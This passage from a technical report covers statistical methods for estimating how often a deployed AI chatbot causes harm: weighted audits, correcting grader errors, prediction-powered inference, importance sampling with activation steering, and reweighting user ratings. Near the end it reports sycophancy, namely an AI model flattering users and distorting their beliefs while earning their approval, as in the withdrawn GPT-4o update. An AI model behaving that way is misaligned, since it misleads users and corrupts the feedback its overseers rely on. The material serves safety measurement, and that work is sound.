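| Harm rate of delivered conversations | 0.20% to 99.2% | 0.32% (about 0.27% to 0.41%) |
| Recall of the check | 0.2% to 100% | 63% (about 50% to 77%) |

The as-deployed harm rate, which divides by all 1,000,000 conversations, also rounds to 0.32%. The intervals come from treating the 12 as a random count. Finding 12 is consistent with a true average from 6.2 to 21.0. An audit of delivered conversations can't include the 20,000 that the guard blocked.

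The whole interval for the harm rate is well below 1%, the point at which a second safety check would become worth adding.

The intervals are still fairly wide because reviewers found only 12 missed harms, and the width depends mainly on that count. Halving the uncertainty about the number missed would take about 40,000 reviews.

The developer also has to apply the sampling weights when combining the two groups. Reviewers have now read 20,000 conversations, 10,000 flagged and 10,000 not, and found 2,012 harmful ones. Pooling them without weights would give a harm rate of 10% and a recall of 99.4%. It would also give a *specificity*, the share of harmless conversations the check leaves unflagged, of 56%, when the true figure is about 99%.

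Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, measured the bias this mistake causes in medicine. The algorithms they studied search health records for patients with a particular outcome, and reviewers read every flagged chart and a random sample of the others. They simulated groups of 3,000 patients in 162 scenarios, varying how common the disease was, how well the algorithm worked and how many unflagged charts reviewers read. Ignoring the sampling probabilities overstated recall by 13 percentage points on average and understated specificity by 38. The weighted estimates overstated recall by about half a point, and their 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time.

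In a stress test, Tang and colleagues made reviewers slightly more likely to read the charts of patients who had the disease, without adjusting the weights to match. This lowered the recall estimates, and the intervals missed the true value more often. An audit of chats could go wrong in a similar way if reviewers could skip transcripts they found long or upsetting.

They also used real records of breast cancer patients at Duke University's health system, where reviewers had read every chart and so knew which patients had a recurrence. An algorithm for detecting recurrence within three years had a recall of 63%. When the researchers repeatedly sampled 125 unflagged charts, each sample contained only about two missed recurrences on average, and 95% of the resulting recall estimates fell between 45% and 87%.

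### Where to spend the reviews

Grouping the unflagged conversations by score and sampling each group separately can give a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. Suppose 70,000 of the unflagged conversations score just below the threshold, and 840 of them are harmful. The other 900,000 contain 324 harmful ones. A simple random sample of 10,000 would include about 720 from the smaller group. If reviewers instead read a random 3,000 from the smaller group and 7,000 from the larger one, the standard error of the estimated number of harmful conversations missed falls from about 334 to about 245. A simple random sample would need about 18,500 reviews to reach the same standard error.

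This split is close to the best one, called Neyman allocation, which makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to the group's size times √(p(1−p)), where p is the harm rate in the group. The developer doesn't know p before the audit. Tang and colleagues estimated it with a small random pilot and switched to Neyman allocation only if the pilot predicted a worthwhile gain. Even when the algorithm's misses were strongly concentrated among high-risk patients, this approach narrowed the intervals by only about 4% on average. In the Duke data it gave no consistent benefit.

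Putting nearly all the reviews near the threshold is also risky. If reviewers read only 500 conversations from the larger group, each harmful one they found would count as 1,800. Most audits would find none there, so their estimates would leave out all 324 harmful conversations in that group.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty with rare cases in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built AI scanners that read transcripts of AI agents taking tests and look for flaws in the tests, such as leaked answers. They oversampled flagged transcripts, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged ones per benchmark, and then weighted each transcript by the inverse of its probability of being sampled.

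One scanner looked for ambiguous instructions about the format of answers. People confirmed 20 transcripts with this flaw, and the scanner had flagged 14 of them, or 70%. Its estimated recall after weighting was only 25% (95% interval 13% to 51%), because each of the six misses represented many transcripts that nobody had read. For a scanner that looked for broken tools, estimated recall was 74% (95% interval 42% to 100%).

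Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed flaws, which they calculated would let them estimate a recall of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. They got at most 62 for any type of flaw. Their graders could also see the scanners' output. A grader who has read a confident explanation of a flaw may be inclined to agree with it, and one who sees that the scanner found nothing may read less carefully. Both effects would make the scanners look better than they are.

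### When graders make mistakes

The estimate of 0.32% assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose a grader marks a share Se of harmful conversations as harmful (its *sensitivity*, which is recall applied to a grader) and passes a share Sp of harmless ones (its specificity). The share it marks as harmful, called the apparent rate, mixes correct detections with false alarms:

apparent rate = Se × true rate + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true rate)

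Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (apparent rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a grader sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 99.9% and an apparent rate of 0.30%, the true rate is 0.0020 / 0.899, or 0.22%. A third of the conversations the grader marked are false alarms, even though it wrongly marks only one harmless conversation in a thousand. If its specificity were 99.7%, false alarms could account for everything it marked, and the corrected rate would be zero. Measuring a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.05 percentage points requires about 15,000 conversations known to be harmless.

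The same error rates would badly distort the audit. Among 10,000 mostly harmless conversations, reviewers with a specificity of 99.9% would raise about 10 false alarms, so perhaps only two of the 12 conversations they marked as harmful really are. Correcting for this would lower the estimated number of harmful conversations the check missed from 1,164 to about 220, and raise its estimated recall from 63% to 91%. Since only 12 conversations need rechecking, several people can reread each one and remove most of the false alarms with little extra work.

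Missed harm is harder to deal with, because it could be anywhere in the 9,988 conversations that reviewers passed. If reviewers miss 10% of the harm in both flagged and unflagged conversations, the harm rate rises from 0.32% to 0.36% but the check's recall stays at 63%. They more likely miss a larger share in unflagged conversations, where the harm is probably less obvious, and the check's true recall would then be below 63%. A second reading of a random sample of the passed conversations would give some evidence of how much harm they missed.

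A grader's error rates can also change with whose answers it grades. The denominator in the Rogan-Gladen formula, Se + Sp − 1, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined language models grading other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B.

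Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. With everything else fixed, halving J roughly doubles the width of the corrected interval. In one comparison, Fiedler found that using the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. A developer could make the same mistake by measuring its grader's errors on an old model and reusing them for a new one, so it should check some of the new model's conversations by hand.

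### Combining many model grades with a few human ones

A language model can grade all 970,000 unflagged conversations, while people can read only a small fraction. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both sets of grades. It takes the model's average grade over the large set and corrects it by the average difference between human and model grades on a random sample:

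estimate = (average model grade) + (average of human grade − model grade in the sample)

Suppose people find 12 harmful conversations in the sample of 10,000. The model marks 10 of those 12 as harmful, plus 16 harmless ones, for a total of 26. That is 14 more than people found, or 0.14% of the sample. The model also marks 0.28% of the 960,000 conversations that people didn't read. Subtracting the excess found in the sample gives a corrected estimate of 0.28% − 0.14% = 0.14% for those conversations.

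The correction is unbiased even if the model grades very badly, and it doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. But it isn't always more precise than using the human grades alone. Here its standard error is about 0.042 points, compared with 0.035 points for the human grades, because the model's false alarms add more noise than its correct detections remove.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and gives the model's grades a weight λ:

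estimate = (human average in the sample) + λ × (model average outside the sample − model average in the sample)

In this example the best λ is about 0.38, roughly the share of the model's alarms that people confirm. The estimate becomes 0.13%, with a standard error of about 0.029 percentage points. Getting that precision from human grades alone would take nearly 15,000 reviews.

When harm is this rare, the developer can get a more precise estimate by using the model's grades to choose which conversations people read. People could read all of the roughly 2,700 conversations the model marked and use the remaining 7,300 reviews on a random sample of the rest. The standard error of the number missed would then be about 160 conversations, compared with about 280 for PPI++ and 335 for the human grades alone.

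*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The researchers estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 graded the comparisons, and the researchers used human choices for only 10% of them. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

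The usual 90% interval, computed from the grader's grades alone, never contained the true win rate for three of the six combinations of grader and model pair. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Plain prediction-powered intervals were 35 to 44 points wide. Rogan-Gladen intervals were almost uninformative, at 76 to 96 points wide. Chen and colleagues also proved that, in large samples, plain prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect.

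These results depend on people grading a random sample, not just flagged cases. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies the method to AI evaluation also assumes a sampling plan that doesn't change in response to earlier results. A developer that uses earlier results to decide which kinds of conversations to review more often needs one of the newer versions of the method that allow for such changes.

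### When reviewers find nothing

An audit that finds no harm doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n random reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n. If the 10,000 reviews had found no harm, the rate among unflagged conversations could still have been as high as 0.03%, or about 290 conversations. Tang and colleagues use a stricter limit that allows a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side, which gives about 355 conversations.

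Graders who miss harm raise the limit to about 3/(n × Se), where Se is the share of harmful conversations they catch. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out flaws in 5% or more of a benchmark's transcripts requires reading about 59 transcripts if the grader is perfect and about 119 if it catches half the flaws. These numbers assume that people confirm every flaw the grader reports, so there are no false alarms.

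Ruling out a harm rate of one in a million takes 3 million reviews with no harmful cases. At that rate, a system with a million conversations a day would still do harm about once a day. Auditors can use probes to look for changes between audits, but probes aren't sensitive enough to replace audits for harms this rare. Sandoval and Topcu simulated ten campaigns that sent a new type of harmful content through a classifier. Their monitor detected all ten, but by the time it raised an alarm, material from the campaign typically made up 11.5% of traffic.

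### Making rare harms more common

*Importance sampling* makes rare events happen more often and then gives each one less weight. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (ICML 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues use it to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They make an unsafe version of the model by *activation steering*, which means averaging the model's internal activity separately over unsafe and safe examples, then adding a multiple of the difference to its activity while it writes.

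They sample k answers from the unsafe version. Each harmful answer x gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model, p(x), divided by its probability under the version that wrote it, q(x):

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(x) p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a grader judges the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives one harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 1 in 10. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, that answer should appear about 50 times. Each appearance counts as 1/1,000, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the estimate is 50/1,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples from the original model, the answer would probably not appear at all.

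The unsafe version should stay close to the original model, because otherwise a few very large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore mix in the original model's predictions or have the original model finish answers that the unsafe version begins. They choose the settings using a small set of prompts.

The experiments used 313 harmful requests and five open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74% of them. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

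The estimated risk also depends heavily on wording. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated risk of about 1 in 8 million, but one of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 28%. A harm rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of the rate when thousands of users ask in their own way.

The method needs the model's weights, so an outside auditor with only ordinary access can't use it. It also relies on an automated grader, whose mistakes carry over into the estimate. The experiments covered single replies to fixed prompts, so they don't measure the harm rate of real traffic, which also depends on how often users send each prompt. The comparison left out prompts that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't directly confirm estimates as low as 1 in 8 million.

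The main risk is that the unsafe version rarely produces some type of harm. In theory the weights correct for this, but a small sample may contain no cases of that harm, and the estimate will usually be too low. For example, a version steered to stop refusing might readily explain how to make a weapon without making more of the subtle medical errors the developer wants to count.

### Extrapolating from smaller tests

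Another approach is to measure how the risk of the worst prompts grows as a test gets larger, then extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces a given behavior. They found that in many cases −log p for the worst prompt follows a power law in the number of prompts.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 typically has a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 100, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 10. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have found nothing.

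To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then extend the line to the share that matters, such as one prompt in 100,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of data.

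The test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated prompts for each. To save computing time, most of the tests measured only the probability of one specific harmful answer, so they missed the same instructions worded differently. Forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the highest elicitation probability in the larger set 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off.

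With only ten prompts, the forecast is sensitive to which ones are in the test, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their requests when the old ones fail.

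## Reweighting user ratings and complaints

In the week of traffic, users rated 9,800 of the delivered conversations, nearly as many as the 10,000 that reviewers read for the audit, and at no cost to the developer. Of these ratings, 2,940 (30%) were thumbs-down. The first step toward a harm rate is to estimate how many users were dissatisfied, including those who left no rating.

### The same ratings from very different users

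The share of thumbs-down depends on how many users are dissatisfied, and also on how willing dissatisfied and satisfied users are to rate. Let d be the share of all conversations that leave the user dissatisfied, and let k be how many times as likely a dissatisfied user is to rate as a satisfied one. If everyone who rates is honest, then

thumbs-down / thumbs-up = k × d / (1 − d)

The left side is 2,940 / 6,860, or about 0.43. If dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate (k = 5), d is 7.9%. If satisfied users are twice as likely to rate (k = 0.5), d is 46%. The ratings are the same either way:

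| | Dissatisfied users five times as likely to rate | Satisfied users twice as likely to rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 77,400 (7.9%) | 452,300 (46%) |
| Share of the dissatisfied who rate | 3.8% | 0.65% |
| Satisfied | 902,600 | 527,700 |
| Share of the satisfied who rate | 0.76% | 1.3% |
| Thumbs-down | 2,940 | 2,940 |
| Thumbs-up | 6,860 | 6,860 |

User ratings could overstate or understate the harm rate. Some people rate only when something goes wrong, but an unhappy user may also close the window without rating, while a grateful one clicks thumbs-up.

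### How much 9,800 ratings are worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for how far the average of any set of records is from the average of the whole population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of conversations with a rating, σ is the standard deviation of dissatisfaction, √(d(1 − d)), and ρ is the correlation across all conversations between getting a rating and leaving the user dissatisfied. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the ratings came about.

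Suppose dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate as satisfied users. The error is then 30% − 7.9%, or about 22 percentage points. Since f is 0.01, the middle term is 9.95. Solving for ρ with σ = 0.27 gives 0.08.

Most people would call a correlation of 0.08 negligible. But if the developer had picked the 9,800 conversations at random, ρ would typically have been about 0.001, one over the square root of the population size. Meng measures the damage by the *effective sample size*, the size of a random sample that would typically be as far off:

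effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

The result is about 1.5, so asking one or two random users would be about as accurate as using all 9,800 ratings. If satisfied users are twice as likely to rate, ρ is −0.03 and the ratings are about as accurate as asking ten random users.

The usual 95% confidence interval does not reflect this error. It runs from 29.1% to 30.9%, far above the true rate of 7.9%. With ten times the traffic and the same rating habits, the developer would have 98,000 ratings and an interval about a third as wide, but the error would still be 22 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

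Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large online survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and planning to vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, found the same problem in a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May 2021, its estimate of vaccine uptake was 70%, against an official figure of 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). By Meng's measure, a random sample of nine adults would typically have been about as accurate. The researchers note in Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate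 COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA* that a smaller survey by the polling company Ipsos was very accurate.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the ratings alone, because that data includes only conversations that users rated. Meng could estimate it for the election only because the votes were later counted. An AI developer has no such count, but it could ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, which works only if nearly all of them answer.

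### Weighting the ratings

Statisticians have three standard ways to adjust data like these. The simplest, *post-stratification*, averages the thumbs-down shares of different groups by group size, as in the earlier example of coding and health reviews. Suppose the week's conversations were about the same two topics:

| Topic | Conversations | Ratings | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-down share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
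| Coding | 700,000 | 2,800 | 560 | 20% |
| Health | 280,000 | 7,000 | 2,380 | 34% |

Health accounts for 71% of the ratings but only 29% of the conversations. Weighting the two shares by conversations instead of by ratings lowers the estimate from 30% to 24%.

*Response weighting* applies the audit's inverse-probability weighting to ratings. Users rated 0.4% of coding conversations and 2.5% of health ones, so each coding rating counts as 250 conversations and each health rating as 40. The estimate is again 24%. With this method, a model can estimate the probability of a rating from dozens of features at once, such as conversation length, time of day and language, which would create far too many groups to tabulate. The developer chose the probabilities in the audit but has to estimate them here, and a small error in a very low probability can produce a very large weight.

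*Doubly robust estimation* adds a model that predicts dissatisfaction, and corrects the predictions in the same way as Rambachan and colleagues did for their bounds. Let m(X) be the predicted chance that a conversation with recorded features X leaves the user dissatisfied, and π(X) the estimated chance that it gets a rating. Let D be 1 for a thumbs-down and 0 for a thumbs-up. The estimate is the average, over all conversations, of

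m(X) + S × (D − m(X)) / π(X)

where S is 1 if the conversation has a rating and 0 if it doesn't. An unrated coding conversation contributes its prediction, 0.20. A coding conversation with a thumbs-down contributes 0.20 + 0.80/0.004, or 200.2, and one with a thumbs-up contributes −49.8. These large corrections cancel out on average if the predictions are right, and remove the bias if the predictions are wrong but the rating probabilities are right. In a large sample, the developer therefore needs only one of the two models to be correct.

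All three methods assume that ratings are missing at random and that every kind of conversation has some chance of being rated. When a program calls the model directly, there is no rating button, so ratings can't represent that traffic.

If dissatisfied users within each topic are five times as likely to rate, the missing-at-random assumption fails. The true share in the two-topic example is then about 6%, and the weighted estimate of 24% is still four times that. (The true share is below the earlier 7.9% because some of the excess thumbs-down now come from overrepresented health conversations.) Doubly robust estimation doesn't help because both of its models are wrong. The prediction model was trained only on people who rated, and the rating model leaves out satisfaction.

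Weighting can even make an estimate worse. For weighted data, Meng's formula becomes

error = ρ_w × √((1 − f + CV²) / f) × σ

where ρ_w is the correlation that remains after weighting and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Uneven weights make the middle term larger, so they help only if they reduce the correlation by more. In the two-topic example, the middle term rises by 38% but the correlation falls by nearly half, and the error shrinks from 24 points to 18.

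### How the corrections perform in tests

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model that predicted their outcomes, then hid some outcomes in five different ways. They measured the model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, and its ability to rank patients on the usual scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect):

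| Which outcomes were on record | Ranking ability (true value 0.84) | Precision (true value 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Mostly cases that were hard to predict | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mostly cases that were easy to predict | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Negative outcomes twice as often as positive | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Positive outcomes twice as often as negative | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Weighting recovered the true values in all five scenarios, including the two where an outcome's chance of being recorded depended on the outcome itself. But Corbin and colleagues wrote the simulation, so they knew those chances and used them as weights. A developer would need to know k to do the same with ratings.

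Recall also stayed correct when the chance of being on record depended only on the outcome. So if users' willingness to rate depends only on their satisfaction, a developer can use the ratings to measure the recall of a classifier that looks for unhappy users. The ratings would still give the wrong precision and the wrong share of unhappy users.

Corbin and colleagues also used real hospital records to simulate an alert that tells doctors not to order a blood test when its result is predictable. If doctors follow the advice, the cases that are easiest to predict never get a recorded result, and the model's measured ranking ability falls by up to 20% even though the model hasn't changed. Withholding a random 5% of the alerts and counting each of those cases 20 times recovered the correct value. A developer can likewise ask a random sample of users for ratings, but it can't make them answer.

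*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends doubly robust estimation to a population with no recorded outcomes, such as patients at a new hospital. A developer would be in this position if it used ratings from a consumer app to judge a business product that doesn't collect any. Ulichney and Coston tested their method using data from real intensive-care patients and simulated outcomes, with fewer outcomes on record for older patients, who were at higher risk. Their method had the least bias in the three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original hospital. In separate simulations, they added a hidden cause that affected both the outcome and whether it was on record. Every method they tested became more biased as the hidden cause grew stronger.

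There is little evidence so far from real conversations with AI. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied a doubly robust correction to an AI health coach that seven students had used. The students rated 280 of 350 replies (80%), and a model predicting which replies got a rating had a ranking ability of 0.71. Recorded features therefore explained some of the pattern in which replies were rated, and weighting can correct for that part. The score doesn't show whether satisfaction also affected who rated. The correction also had a much smaller share of missing ratings to account for than it would in the week of traffic, where only 1% of replies were rated.

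### Modeling who rates

Morandi and Viswanathan tried to estimate user satisfaction when dissatisfied users are more likely to leave ratings. They needed data with a known satisfaction rate, so they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored AI models' answers to about 64,000 prompts. They took 20,000 answers and counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, which gave a true satisfaction rate of 62.5%. They then sorted the prompts into 18 topics and dropped the 49% of answers whose prompts didn't fit any of them.

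The users were simulated, and all who rated did so honestly. Satisfied users had a 2% to 12% chance of rating, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were up to 10 times as likely to rate. Overall, 16.7% of answers got a rating, many times the share in most real products.

For each topic, the data give two numbers, the share of answers with a thumbs-up and the share with a thumbs-down. These depend on three unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied, how often satisfied users rate, and how often dissatisfied users rate. Many combinations of the three fit the data equally well, just as in the week of traffic. Morandi and Viswanathan chose between them using *priors*, which are assumptions about how plausible each value is before the data are taken into account. Their informed priors put the rating rate of satisfied users at around 7% and k at around 2.5, but allowed either to be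 considerably higher or lower. They kept the prior on the share of satisfied users vague.

The table below gives each estimate's error in percentage points as the highest possible k increases. The two columns on the right come from the same model with different priors.

| Highest k | Raw mean | Weighted by topic | Weak priors | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
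| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The informed model's error ranged from 4 to 13 points. The paper's abstract lists the raw mean's error as 25 to 43 points, but the lower figure should be 2.5. When the highest k was 10, the four models with weak priors were off by 22 to 33 points. One of them overcorrected and estimated satisfaction at 85%.

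When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the informed model did worst because its priors led it to correct for a bias that wasn't there. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations with a highest k of 10, but they were typically about 40 points wide.

The test also favored the informed model by giving it information that real developers don't have. Its prior of 7% for satisfied users is exactly the middle of the range from which the simulation drew their rating rates.

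The ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up equals k × d / (1 − d), where d is the share of dissatisfied users, so developers can't work out k from this ratio without already knowing d. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that developers can still get suitable priors from their own feedback counts. They assume that about half of users are satisfied, which makes k equal to the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. Putting that k back into the formula gives a dissatisfaction rate of 50%, whatever the counts.

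For the week of traffic, the shortcut gives k = 0.43. If the true k is 5, the prior's center is nearly 12 times too low, about four standard deviations from the truth on the scale they use.

They respond that their priors are wide enough to absorb such errors as long as true satisfaction is between 30% and 70%. They consider this range wider than is reasonable for any commercial product, but their introduction cites a deployed system with an estimated true quality of 83%. Even between 30% and 70%, the k that fits a given set of counts varies more than fivefold, while their prior spans a factor of only 3.3 from one standard deviation below its center to one above.

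The informed model is still useful if the developer learns k from somewhere else. Suppose a survey of randomly chosen users, nearly all of whom answer, finds that 7.9% are dissatisfied. That implies k = 5. The survey already gives the current dissatisfaction rate, but the developer can use k to interpret later ratings. If thumbs-down rise from 30% to 40% the next month, dissatisfaction has risen to about 12%, provided k hasn't changed. The same rise in thumbs-down would occur if satisfaction stayed the same and k increased from 5 to 7.8.

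Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 Claude.ai interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so weighting by topic would not have removed the trend. The rise may reflect a change in Claude, in its users, or in which users chose to rate. For example, if better models gave people fewer basic errors to complain about, other problems would make up more of the rated conversations.

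### When users approve of harmful answers

Besides the selection problem of which users rate, ratings have a measurement problem, because a user can approve of a harmful answer. Meng's formula assumes the recorded values are correct, so it doesn't cover this error. Even if every user rated every conversation, the developer would know how many users were dissatisfied but not how many answers were harmful.

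User dissatisfaction reveals little about harm. The audit estimated that about 3,164 delivered conversations were harmful. If users were dissatisfied with 77,400 conversations, at least about 96% of those were harmless, even if users disliked every harmful one.

Suppose instead that users dislike one in five harmful answers, and that 3.8% of those users rate the answer, the same share as among other dissatisfied users. Harmful answers then account for about 24 of the week's 2,940 thumbs-down. If the number of harmful answers doubled, the developer would probably not notice, because there would be only about 24 more thumbs-down, and chance alone moves the weekly total by about 54 in either direction.

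Some harms raise user ratings. Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, and also for those with signs that this had actually happened. These users had come to believe things like conspiracy theories, often acted on them, and mostly went on believing them. As far as they knew, the chatbot had told them the truth, so they had no reason to click thumbs-down.

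Approval was well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values or made judgments that weren't really theirs. But low ratings are expected here, because Sharma and colleagues often recognized these cases by the user's expressions of regret. Ratings gave a better warning of distorted actions than of distorted beliefs, although signs of distorted beliefs were more than twice as common in their separate random sample of conversations (0.048% against 0.018%).

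This evidence is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Still, the pattern was consistent across topics, and it is the opposite of what a developer needs from a measure of harm. Training on such ratings can make a model worse, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users.

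### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints and incident reports miss some harms and may include cases where no harm occurred. For a harm to be reported, a person has to notice it, connect it to the AI system, know where to report it and take the trouble to do so. Sharma and colleagues point out that people may act on bad advice without ever realizing it was bad. The developer can investigate each complaint to check whether harm occurred, but it can't find unreported harms this way.

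Suppose the developer confirms 40 complaints about harm in the week's unflagged conversations. The audit estimated 1,164 harmful unflagged conversations, so about 3% led to a confirmed complaint. Given the audit's margin of error, the share could be from 2% to 7%. If there are 80 confirmed complaints the next week, harm may have doubled, or a news story may have prompted more people to report it. Another random audit could help show which happened.

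Confirmed complaints establish a minimum number of harmful conversations, in this case 40. They can also reveal harms that a random sample would probably miss. If a new type of harm occurred in only those 40 of the 970,000 unflagged conversations, a random audit of 10,000 of them would have about a two-in-three chance of missing it entirely.

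## Heckman's correction for outcomes that are not missing at random

A transcript doesn't show whether the man with the blood test stopped taking his medicine, so the developer has to ask him, and he may not answer. Weighting the answers won't give the right average if being harmed itself makes users more or less likely to respond. Economists use Heckman's correction for this situation. It models the decision to respond together with the outcome and estimates how strongly the two are linked.

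The classic example is estimating what women in general could earn when wages are recorded only for women who have jobs. The unrecorded reasons why some women work may also affect what employers would pay them. *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977) treats the resulting bias as the effect of an omitted variable. A regression on working women leaves out the average effect of those unrecorded reasons among women who work, and adding an estimate of that average to the regression can correct the bias. Leaving it out can also create false patterns. Children affect whether a woman works, so the number of children may appear to affect wages among working women even if employers pay mothers the same as everyone else.

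### Two equations with linked errors

Let Y be the outcome, such as a wage or a score for how severe a harm was. The model has a selection equation and an outcome equation:

S = 1 if wγ + u > 0, and S = 0 otherwise

Y = xβ + ε, recorded only if S = 1

Here w stands for the recorded features that affect whether a case is observed, and x for those that affect the outcome. The coefficients γ and β measure the effects of w and x. The errors u and ε contain the effects of everything unrecorded. The model assumes that u and ε are jointly normal, with means of zero, standard deviations of 1 and σ, and correlation ρ. An unrecorded cause that affects both whether a case is observed and whether harm occurs makes ρ differ from zero. If ρ is zero, outcomes are missing at random.

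The size of the bias follows in three steps:

1. Because the errors are jointly normal, ε equals ρσu plus a remainder that has a mean of zero and is independent of u.
2. A case is observed only if u is greater than −wγ. The mean of ε among observed cases is therefore ρσ times the mean of u above that cutoff.
3. For a standard normal variable, the mean above −c is φ(c)/Φ(c), where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c and Φ(c) is the area to its left. This quantity is the *inverse Mills ratio*, λ(c).

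Putting these together gives

E(Y | S=1, x, w) = xβ + ρσ λ(wγ)

So the observed mean exceeds the true mean by ρσλ, or falls below it if ρ is negative. The ratio λ depends only on the chance of a response, Φ(wγ). It is 0.11 when 95% of people respond, 0.80 when half do, 2.06 when 5% do and 2.67 when 1% do.

### The two-step estimator

Heckman proposed estimating the model in two steps:

1. Use all cases to fit a *probit* model, which predicts the chance of being observed as Φ(wγ). Calculate λ for each observed case.
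2. Use the observed cases to regress Y on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients estimate β.

The corrected mean is then the average of xβ over all cases, observed or not. The usual standard errors from the second step are wrong, partly because λ is estimated, so software has to adjust them.

Heckman applied the method to a 1967 survey of American women aged 30 to 44 and found evidence of selection bias in the equations for how much they worked, but little in the equation for hourly wages. Researchers therefore have to estimate the correction separately for each outcome.

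If everyone has the same chance of responding, λ is the same for everyone. A regression then estimates the features' effects correctly, and only the intercept is biased. This is enough for an economist studying how much schooling raises wages, but a developer wants an average, which depends on the intercept. To separate the true average from the bias, the developer needs a variable that changes λ without changing the outcome.

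### A faint request and a prominent one

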